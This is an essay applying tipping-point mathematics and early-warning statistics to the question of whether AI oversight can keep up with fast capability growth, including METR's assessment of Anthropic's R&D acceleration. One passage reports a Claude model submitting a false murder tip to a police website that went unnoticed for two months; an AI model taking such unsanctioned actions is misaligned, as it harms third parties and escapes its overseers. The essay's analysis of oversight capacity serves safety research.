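The speed can fall below zero only if the checks get worse, not merely stop improving. This could happen if tired reviewers approve code for the monitoring system without reading it, or if experienced reviewers resign and take their knowledge with them. In either case, a pause in AI development might not be enough for the team to recover on its own.

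This example is plausible, but its numbers are invented to match the equation, and a real team might behave quite differently. Managers might notice the backlog and hire more people, or reduce the amount of work that needs checking by restricting what the AI is allowed to do. Unlike peat, governments can also become alarmed and respond more strongly, as the Trump administration apparently did in reaction to Claude Mythos.

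People can also prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet, unlike peat, which responds only to the temperature it has reached. If oversight improves at a planned speed p in addition to its response to the lag, the critical rate in the equations rises from μ to μ + p. If μ is 1 and people correctly plan for growth of 0.5, the system can survive speeds of up to 1.5. This makes forecasting and early preparation more valuable, provided the emergencies don't also take up the time set aside for planning.

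Another difference is that λ is external in the mathematical model. The peat doesn't affect the weather, but oversight can affect AI development. A developer that finds a problem may delay its next model, which slows λ just when x is falling behind. Weak oversight could instead let a company use AI more aggressively in its own research, which would speed up λ. A model of AI governance would need to include both effects, and either could move the critical rate or remove it.

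### The search for a critical rate

The closest published application to AI is by Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*. They list AI outpacing its regulators as a possible case of rate-induced tipping, alongside coral reefs, growing cities and financial crises. They write that AI development exceeds the pace of governance "by many orders of magnitude", but they don't measure either speed. Their claim seems too strong, because the capability measures discussed earlier double in months and major laws take years, which suggests a ratio closer to ten than to thousands.

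Their general model is still useful because it shows how a system containing a linear follower can tip. In the model, a system adapts to outside conditions at a speed of α times its mismatch with them, and its healthy state disappears if the mismatch exceeds one unit. When conditions change steadily at speed r, the mismatch settles at r/α, so the system survives a long period of change only if r is below α. Adaptation never weakens in this model, but whatever depends on it can still collapse. For a regulator, the adapting part might be its technical knowledge, and the part that collapses might be public trust in its decisions.

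Vasconcelos and colleagues then link many such systems in a network, so that each one's ability to adapt depends on its neighbours. The systems with the fewest connections collapse first, and the better-connected ones become less able to adapt as their neighbours fail. This dependence is a more convincing reason to expect the restoring force in AI governance to weaken than tired reviewers alone. For example, a national regulator may rely on outside evaluators for evidence, and the evaluators may rely on developers for access. If the evaluators can no longer produce useful tests, the regulator will also adapt more slowly, even if its own staff are coping well.

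Other work comes close to this question but does not answer it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, propose principles for when governments should act and what level of risk should trigger regulation. *The enrichment paradox* derives a tipping point, but it is a critical level of AI capability, not a critical rate. The paper adds that current evidence supports the rates of skill loss in its model but not the thresholds. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) mentions applications in neuroscience, engineering and economic competition, so the idea has spread beyond climate science.

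No published study appears to estimate a critical rate for AI oversight, so nobody can say whether capabilities are growing at half that rate or twice it, or whether such a rate exists. An estimate would first need a measure of what oversight can handle, which doesn't exist, and then data on how fast oversight improves depending on how far it lags behind capabilities.

Researchers could start with a single organisation. When a review team's workload surges, the researchers could plant known errors in the work it checks, then record how many it catches and how much time it spends improving its methods. If improvement merely levels off during the surge, the team has a capacity limit. If its methods deteriorate and don't recover after the workload returns to normal, it has probably tipped. To tell whether speed was the cause, the researchers would need to compare the team with a similar one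 whose workload reached the same level more slowly.

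## Whether warning signs would appear in time

If people could see that oversight of AI was starting to fail, they might still have time to slow development, hire more reviewers or restrict what AI is allowed to do. Climate scientists and ecologists look for *early-warning signals*, which are statistical changes that may come before a system shifts abruptly into a different state. Such a signal helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay after a warning into the time people need to reach a decision and the time before their action takes effect. If a government needs six months to decide and its action takes a year to work, a correct warning one year ahead comes six months too late.

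### Slower recovery

The best-known signal is *critical slowing down*. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the valley that holds the ball gets shallower before it disappears, so the ball takes longer to roll back after each small knock. An observer can measure this slowing without seeing the valley.

Let y be the ball's distance from its resting point. Near the bottom of the valley,

dy = −κy dt + σ dW

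where κ is the recovery rate, dW stands for random knocks and σ is their strength. If κ and σ stay constant, the variance of y settles at σ²/(2κ), and the correlation between two measurements taken Δ apart (the *autocorrelation*) is exp(−κΔ). As κ falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

Suppose a company records once a week how far the length of its review queue is from normal, and σ² is 2.

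| Recovery rate κ, per week | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance | Autocorrelation over one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 19 days | 4 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 14 weeks | 20 | 0.95 |

Variance can rise even when recovery is not slowing. If the knocks become twice as strong and κ stays at 1, the variance rises from 1 to 4, just as it does when κ falls to 0.25. The autocorrelation stays at 0.37 if only the knocks change, so it is safer to look for a rise in both variance and autocorrelation.

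Both signals also need a lot of data. With 52 weekly measurements, the standard error of the autocorrelation is about 0.13 when the true value is 0.37 and 0.09 when it is 0.78, so the ranges of plus or minus two standard errors overlap slightly. A year of records is therefore barely enough to tell a healthy queue from one that recovers at a quarter of the speed. AI time horizons would also grow severalfold in that year, so κ would probably change while the company was measuring it.

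Predicting *when* a system will tip is harder still. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that near a *fold* bifurcation, where the resting state vanishes, the square of κ falls in a straight line if conditions change steadily. Near a *Hopf* bifurcation, where the system starts to oscillate, κ itself falls in a straight line. If κ falls from 1 to 0.8 over a year, the tipping point is then about 1.8 years away in the first case and four years away in the second.

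Du Plessis and colleagues also list the standard method's assumptions. Conditions must change slowly and in a consistent direction, the noise must be weak and simple, and the system must be close enough to the bifurcation for these straight-line rules to hold. Slow change is the hardest of these to assume for AI, because the worry is that capabilities will grow too fast.

### When speed is the cause

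In rate-induced tipping, the valley keeps its shape, but a warning signal can still show how far the ball has fallen behind. A ball that lags behind a moving valley sits partway up the side, where the pull back to its usual position is weaker. In the tipping example used earlier, a follower with lag L catches up at a speed of L(2 − L), so small disturbances fade at a rate of 2 − 2L. With no lag, this rate is 2. When the target moves at 90% of the critical speed, the lag settles at 0.68, the rate falls to 0.63 and the variance roughly triples.

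Lag takes time to build up, so the warning signal can come late. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, studied the same equation with a target that starts slowly, moves fastest at time zero and slows to a stop after travelling three units. They set the peak speed slightly below the critical value and added weak noise, which tipped about 36% of runs. At time zero, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. But tipping was also delayed and was most likely at about time 1.5, so both signals still came before it.

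That isn't much warning. In this model, a small disturbance fades by half in 0.35 units of time, so tipping is most likely about four such periods after the peak speed. For an organisation that normally takes a month to recover halfway from a disturbance, that would be roughly four months, and some of that time would pass before anyone could be confident of the signal.

Ritchie and Sieber also calculated their signals from the whole range of possible runs at each moment. A real observer has only one history and must average over its recent past. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, calculated the signals this second way for 60,000 simulated runs that tipped and 60,000 that didn't. The autocorrelation was indistinguishable between the two groups. The variance rose in both groups, with substantial overlap between them. An observer might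 be able to tell from these signals that a system is under strain, but could not use them to predict which runs would tip.

Part of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Ritchie and Sieber (2017), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, derived an approximation for the chance that noise tips a system whose speed stays below the critical rate. They propose using it to estimate how often warnings will be false or missing. Even someone who knew the equations perfectly could predict only that about 36% of the runs in their earlier example would tip, not which ones, so a warning can be right about the danger even if the system doesn't tip.

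### False alarms

Researchers often test warning signals on past collapses, which can make the signals look better than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare the problem to a criminal trial. An innocent person may be very unlikely to match a witness's description, but in a city of millions several may match, so a match doesn't prove guilt. Likewise, stable systems may rarely collapse by chance, but anyone who searches the historical record for collapses will find some of these cases.

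Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept every parameter constant, so the population was not moving towards a bifurcation, but chance alone still caused 266 collapses. In the 500 measurements before each collapse, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to show a rising trend than in runs where the population survived. A population has to suffer a quick series of losses to cross the threshold, and measurements that keep moving in one direction look highly correlated.

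These were not successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse. When the signal appeared, each population still tended strongly to return to its normal size, and a collapse was unlikely. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a fold bifurcation, which raised no false alarm in any of the 266 cases. They caution that this method may also be subject to the bias.

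Finding an overworked safety team before every AI incident would not show that overwork is a reliable warning sign, because many overworked teams never have a serious incident. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 organisations are approaching a failure of oversight, and that a signal detects 90% of them but also flags 20% of the rest. It flags 45 organisations correctly and 190 wrongly, so only about 19% of the flagged organisations are approaching a failure.

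Such a signal could still be worth acting on. At 19%, a precaution that reliably prevents the failure is worthwhile if the harm is more than about five times the precaution's cost. An extra week of testing might easily meet this threshold, while a long halt to development would need much stronger evidence or much greater harm. Du Plessis and colleagues add that if a precaution costs nothing, people should take it without waiting for a warning.

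More data does not automatically solve the problem. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that common signals can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. Analysts usually calculate these signals in overlapping windows of time, so neighbouring values share much of their data. A standard trend test treats those values as independent, and with a long enough record it will find a statistically significant trend whether or not there is a real signal. Some failures may also give no warning at all, since purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance (*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, 2013).

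### Faster change and shorter warnings

Even when critical slowing down gives a warning, faster change can leave less time to respond. Pavithran and Sujith tested this in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), using a metre-long tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. At about 600 watts, the air inside goes abruptly from near silence to large pressure oscillations, which can damage rocket engines. They raised the voltage at different speeds and measured the pressure 10,000 times a second.

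Autocorrelation gave a warning well before the oscillations began, while variance started to rise only about when the oscillations did. The warning time from autocorrelation shrank as the voltage rose faster, following an inverse power law, and at very fast rates it could be too short for anyone to act. The onset of the oscillations is a bifurcation, the case the signals were designed for, and the experimenters had far more frequent measurements than anyone has for AI oversight.

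The speed can also change partway through. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied a slow "upstream" system that drives a faster "downstream" one. Their method estimates the recovery rate in a moving window over a single record of measurements, then extrapolates the trend to a stated date. They tested it on simulated systems, half of which tipped.

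The method can work well when conditions move steadily towards a fold bifurcation. It can fail if conditions reverse, if the system is too far from the bifurcation for the trend to hold, or if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover. In a cascade, the upstream system may change gradually for a long time and then tip quickly. If the downstream system tips during that rapid change, the warning typically lasts only about as long as the upstream tipping, no matter how long the gradual change lasted.

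Experienced engineers at an AI company might grow dissatisfied over several years and then resign within a month, and the daily checks of AI work might fail soon afterwards. Weekly statistics on those checks could look normal for years and give only a few weeks' warning. A survey of the engineers might reveal the problem much earlier.

### Newer methods

Because the standard signals did not separate their two groups of simulated runs, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to tell them apart. The network receives a segment of one run and estimates the probability that the run will tip. They trained it on 97,200 segments and tested it on 12,000 others. Its accuracy rose from about 60% at 100 time steps before tipping to 95% at 10 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. In the model that Ritchie and Sieber used, 100 steps is only one unit of time, so the network was reliable only shortly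 before tipping.

They also tested a model of an oscillating system and one of the peat runaway. Networks trained on one system could often predict tipping in another, or at speeds they had not been trained on. The oscillating system was harder to predict, and good results at unfamiliar speeds required training data from the other two systems as well. But Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each distance from tipping, and they acknowledge that nobody knows this distance in practice. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) drops the fixed distances and gives a running probability of collapse for the AMOC, a system of Atlantic currents that carries heat north. The method still learns from a large set of simulations, and AI oversight has no realistic simulator to supply thousands of examples. Du Plessis and colleagues also warn that such networks are prone to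 false alarms on cases unlike their training data.

Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, approximate a system's behaviour with a small number of simple patterns, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at its own rate, and track the error of that approximation. The error should rise when the system can no longer keep up with its surroundings. The method uses measurements of the system and, for rate-induced tipping, a record of whatever is driving it.

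In simulations of rate-induced tipping, this error was better than autocorrelation or variance at separating runs that tipped from runs that didn't. Nathaniel and colleagues also applied the method to ten runs of a NASA climate model, using sea ice passing through the Denmark Strait as the driver. The Atlantic currents weakened markedly in two runs, and the error rose earlier and further in those two. That is encouraging, but two cases are very few. The results also depended on choosing a good driver. In a simpler ocean model, a rising error was hard to interpret without comparing it to runs that had not tipped.

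This method fits the AI problem best because it compares a response with its driver. The driver could be a measure of AI capability, and the response could be how quickly a company finds and fixes errors. But there is only one history of AI development, with no second run for comparison in which oversight is known to have survived. Comparing companies might help a little, although they differ in many other ways.

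### Measuring the response to AI

All of these methods look for strain in the system that has to keep up, which here is oversight, so the evidence has to come from the people and procedures that respond to AI. Erratic benchmark scores are not evidence of critical slowing down in oversight, nor is a smooth capability curve evidence that oversight is coping. Four possible indicators are the time to detect incidents, the backlog of evaluations, the time to repair faults and the share of AI work that people review.

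The *time to detect incidents* is how long a problem can continue before anyone begins to respond. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so the harm seems to have been small. But in two months, time horizons grow by about 22% if they double every seven months and 49% if they double every three and a half. If a more harmful action went unnoticed for as long, the company could be using a more capable model before it started to investigate.

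The case is evidence of a slow response, but a single delay can't show whether detection is getting slower. The two months include both the time to notice the tip and the time to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the first, and a strict disclosure rule would shorten the second. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. So a company can take strong action once it knows about a problem, even if it was slow to find it.

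Average detection times are also flawed because they leave out incidents that nobody has found. Any July incident known by the end of October must have been found in less than four months, so the average for recent incidents will look too short. A company can avoid this by planting harmless test incidents and recording how long its staff take to notice each one, and which ones they never notice.

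An *evaluation backlog* that counts only models waiting for an existing test can be zero even when the test is too easy to measure their capabilities. METR, for example, could still run its tests on new models after its longest time-horizon estimates had become unreliable. A better measure would also count the dangerous capabilities that lack an adequate test and track how long each has gone without one.

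The *share of AI work reviewed* should be read alongside a measure of review quality. Suppose reviewers check 80% of the work and catch 70% of the errors in it, or 56% of all errors. A year later they check 90% of the work but, because they are rushed, catch 40% of the errors in it, or 36% of all errors. A falling share can also be harmless if the company has automated routine checks and kept people reviewing the most important decisions.

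### Overload and tipping

The *time to repair* matters because finding a problem doesn't fix it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed.

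The growing backlog is good evidence that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, but much weaker evidence that repair is about to collapse. AI could have suddenly become better at finding flaws while maintainers kept fixing them at the same rate. Some flaws are also more urgent than others, and the ledger may be slow to record fixes. The totals alone don't show how long each flaw has waited or whether monthly fixes are rising or falling.

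Even a real slowdown in recovery may only mean that a team is near its capacity. Suppose a team can handle 100 reports a week and has a backlog of 100. If 80 new reports arrive each week, it clears the backlog in five weeks. If 95 arrive, it takes 20 weeks. Recovery takes four times as long, much like the slowdown before a bifurcation, but the team works as well as ever. If the number of new reports falls again, the team recovers fully.

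Tipping would require the backlog itself to reduce the number of flaws the team can fix. Suppose two teams can each fix 100 flaws a month when their queues are short, and each now has 5,000 open reports. One still fixes 100 a month. The other fixes only 20, because its staff spend most of their time sorting duplicates and answering questions about old reports. If new reports fall to 50 a month for each team, the first team's backlog shrinks by 50 a month and the second team's grows by 30, although the second team could have handled 50 a month before the backlog built up.

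The two backlogs are the same size today, so only the number of fixes distinguishes the teams. Companies and software maintainers could publish that number each week, along with the number of new reports and the size of the backlog. Quarterly figures would be far too infrequent, because a regulator would need 13 years to collect the 52 measurements that were barely enough in the earlier example.

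## Which capability measurements separate steep growth from early arrival

When a new AI model scores far above the trend, capabilities may be growing faster than before, or one advance may have come early, with growth then continuing at its old rate. Faster growth is worse because it leaves less time to respond to every danger still ahead. Researchers can often distinguish the two cases from the scores of the next few models, but not from a single score.

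### Three ways to beat a trend

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year. Then the trend breaks, and three months later a developer releases a model that scores 5 points above the old trend line.

Capability may have made a *one-time jump* of 5 points and then gone on growing at 10 points a year. Growth may instead have moved to a *lasting steeper slope*, with the extra 5 points building up steadily over three months. That is 20 extra points a year, so capability would now be growing at 30 points a year. Or growth may have a *rising slope*, which began at the old rate and has been getting steeper since. In the simplest version, the excess over the old trend quadruples whenever the time since the break doubles.

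| Description | Points above old trend after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 years |
| Lasting steeper slope | 5 | 10 | 15 | 1 year |
| Rising slope | 5 | 20 | 45 | 3.5 months |

The last column puts the warning level 20 points above where the index stood at the break, and the dangerous level 50 points above it. On the old trend, the window between them would have been three years. After a jump, both levels arrive six months early and the window is still three years. With a steeper slope, the window shrinks to a third of its former length. (If the jump itself falls between the two levels, the window loses six months.)

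A jump and a steeper slope can also happen together. Suppose the model at six months is 7 points above the old trend. The excess grew by 2 points in three months, so the new slope is steeper by 8 points a year. The steeper slope accounts for 2 of the first model's 5 extra points, and the jump accounts for the other 3. Two models are therefore enough to estimate a jump and a change of slope, but checking whether the slope is still rising requires a third.

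### Measurement error and irregular releases

The test depends on the difference between two scores, and each score contains some error. If each has a standard error of σ points, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4σ. The table shows how much time must pass between two models before a change of slope adds up to twice that standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously.

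| Standard error of each score | Slope triples, from 10 to 30 a year | Slope doubles, from 10 to 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 3 points | 5.1 months | 10.2 months |

These times are optimistic because they assume analysts know the old trend exactly. With a 3-point error, outsiders might need most of a year to be sure that a developer had doubled its rate of progress, and by then a one-year response window would be nearly over.

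The model that first caused concern is also a biased starting point, because people noticed it for its unusually high score, and such scores are more likely than others to be inflated by chance. The next model is better evidence, since nobody chose it for its score.

Measuring growth by release dates can also be misleading, because a developer can finish a model long before releasing it. Suppose capability really is growing at 30 points a year, and the developer finishes its second model four months after the break but releases it at six. At release, the model will be 5 points above the old trend instead of 10, just as it would be after a one-time jump.

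More frequent releases can make capability growth look faster than it is. If capability grows steadily at 10 points a year and a developer releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average 2.5 points behind what it could release. With monthly releases, the average lag is only 0.4 points. A developer that switches to monthly releases therefore appears to gain about 2 points on its trend, although its research is no faster.

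### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a fuller version of this test, in which researchers fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Testing the forecasts matters because a flexible curve can fit past data very well and still forecast badly.

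Three of the four measures, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, gave strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a slope about two to three times as steep. On any single measure, several upward-bending curves forecast about as well, so the data could not establish an exact growth rate or rule out a rising slope.

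The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

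The researchers prepared the data in four ways to deal with irregular releases. One way connects successive record-setting models with a line, so that a burst of releases doesn't count as faster progress. Their main conclusions held in all four.

The time horizon shows a similar pattern. Its doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half (roughly 105 days), so the slope on a logarithmic scale rose from 1.7 doublings a year to 3.4. *METR Time Horizons* places the newer doubling time midway between three months, for models from 2025 alone, and four months, for models from 2024 and 2025 together.

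A temporary rise in the growth rate eventually looks like a jump. If the faster pace continued for two years and then ended, the time horizon would be about ten times as long as on the old trend. From then on, capabilities would arrive two years early but grow at the old rate. So even a correct finding that growth has become steeper is weak evidence about a response window that opens after the steep period ends.

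The result also depends on which success rate is used. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the horizon at 80% success rose quickly while developers were expanding reinforcement learning, then seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model, which is closer to a jump than to a lasting increase in the growth rate. Another reader suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates, since the 50% and 80% horizons had previously moved together. There are too few recent models to rule out either explanation.

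The time horizon is now much less useful for detecting the next change. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task in METR's set took about 30 hours. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, estimating its horizon requires extrapolating past them. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, Todd inferred a horizon of around 40 hours from its AECI score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the same model, used a similar conversion and got 87 hours. The gap between these estimates is more than one doubling, or about four months of progress at the faster pace. Because both estimates are derived from the AECI, neither is an independent check on it.

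Benchmarks may also misstate how fast AI is improving at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI and Google data on AI's performance on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, benchmarks would exaggerate what AI can do but still show correctly how fast it was improving. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but this kind of evidence could show that a benchmark's steep slope is misleading.

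### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on the AECI and Mythos Preview about 161. AECI scores had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so Anthropic seemed to have made six months of progress in two.

Anthropic's estimates of the new slope varied widely with the date chosen for the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. This would be expected if much of the gain was a jump, because spreading the same jump over fewer months gives a steeper slope. But growth that really did steepen after Opus 4.6 would have the same effect.

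One of several explanations offered that spring was an unusually large amount of training compute. Todd observed that Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A developer that scales up faster than usual brings future capabilities forward, but it can't keep increasing its spending at that rate, so growth should return to its old slope. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a speculative estimate of 10^27 training operations, which is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict for a leading model. The run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

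Another possibility was that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks, some of which are part of the AECI, than for public ones. Todd's best guess was that the AECI also contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Either would make Mythos look further ahead on the AECI than on an independent index.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale, where Mythos seemed to be on the industry's trend. Todd first treated this as a conflict between two indices, but a reader replied that the conversion only placed the same Anthropic data beside other companies' scores. A model can be far above its own company's trend and still be on the industry's trend if the company used to be behind. The conversion was rough, however, and at least one of its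 scores did not match the public figure.

Finally, the acceleration could have been real and lasting, either because AI was acquiring general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks or because research had become faster. Todd thought a fluke, catching up and extra compute were the most plausible explanations but could not rule out the others. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

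Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, could not settle whether the frontier had jumped or begun to climb faster. Anthropic placed it about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview, and that difference seemed to favour a jump. But Opus 4.7 was the less capable model, so it could not show where the frontier was heading. Nine days was also too short a gap, because even if all of Mythos Preview's lead had come from a steeper slope since Opus 4.6, the frontier would have gained less than one extra point in that time. The test needed more models at least as capable as Mythos Preview.

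### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn Anthropic had such models, though it had not released all of them. METR examined the company's data and published its findings on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

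METR had unusually good access for an outside evaluator. It saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The main public evidence is a comparison of growth rates. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

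A response window that would have lasted 24 months at the old pace lasts less than 13 months if growth is 1.9 times as fast, and 17 months if it is 1.4 times as fast. Across METR's analysis choices, the window could last from about 8 months to nearly 22. The confidence interval covers only chance variation within one analysis, so the wider range better reflects the remaining uncertainty.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their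 models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor baseline for Anthropic's.

The assessment is more informative than the spring debate because it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single step at Mythos with no change in slope afterwards. The internal models supply the later scores that the test needs. Mowshowitz argues that these scores rule out that explanation, and notes that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

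METR's data do not rule out a jump followed by a smaller change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found a good fit with a later slope 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times when allowing ten weeks for the effects of Mythos to appear. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay suggests that this may apply only to the change in slope. Overall compute could have grown steadily while Anthropic put an unusual amount into one model.

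The graph also contains less information than its number of points suggests. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the scores in each pair are not independent, and an error in one would probably appear in the other. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would be a rising slope, but the error bars are large, and dprkay thinks noise could also explain it.

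In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a stronger case that Anthropic was catching up. The slope of the industry's ECI frontier roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI accelerated and then overtook everyone else. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in public ECI scores as well as Anthropic's own. So each company seems to have sped up once, by a similar factor, and the frontier has not become four times as steep. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have gained the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

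This explanation is consistent with the lower figure for all developers. It would make METR's result less alarming as a sign of compounding growth, but Anthropic's slope would still be steeper while the benefits lasted. nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's slope is now steeper than OpenAI's, which is how it caught up and took the lead. Anthropic's slope therefore now largely determines how fast the frontier moves, and safeguards have to keep pace with the frontier.

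### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

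Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for more than the AECI comparison, and the missing evidence may not all point the same way.

Redaction can greatly change the impression a document gives. In August, for example, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one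 of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

The difference matters in practice because one of Anthropic's own policy thresholds depends on whether progress has doubled, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but says they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

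### Scoring forecasts on pace

A detailed forecast implies a rate of progress as well as dates. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes AI progress month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario's predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

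Quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, with wide variation between them. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by October. The scenario had allowed about two months for that rise and it took about six, so the forecast was wrong by four months on the date and by a factor of three on the pace.

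At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. It would start later and last 50% longer, giving people more time to respond while it was under way. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

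A pace score can confuse a late start with slow growth. Suppose a forecast expects three milestones after 6, 12 and 18 months. If they arrive after 9, 15 and 21 months, each is three months late but the intervals between them are as forecast. If they arrive after 9, 18 and 27 months, progress is a third slower than forecast. Both cases score 67% (6/9) at the first milestone. By the third, the late start scores 86% (18/21), while slow growth still scores 67% (18/27).

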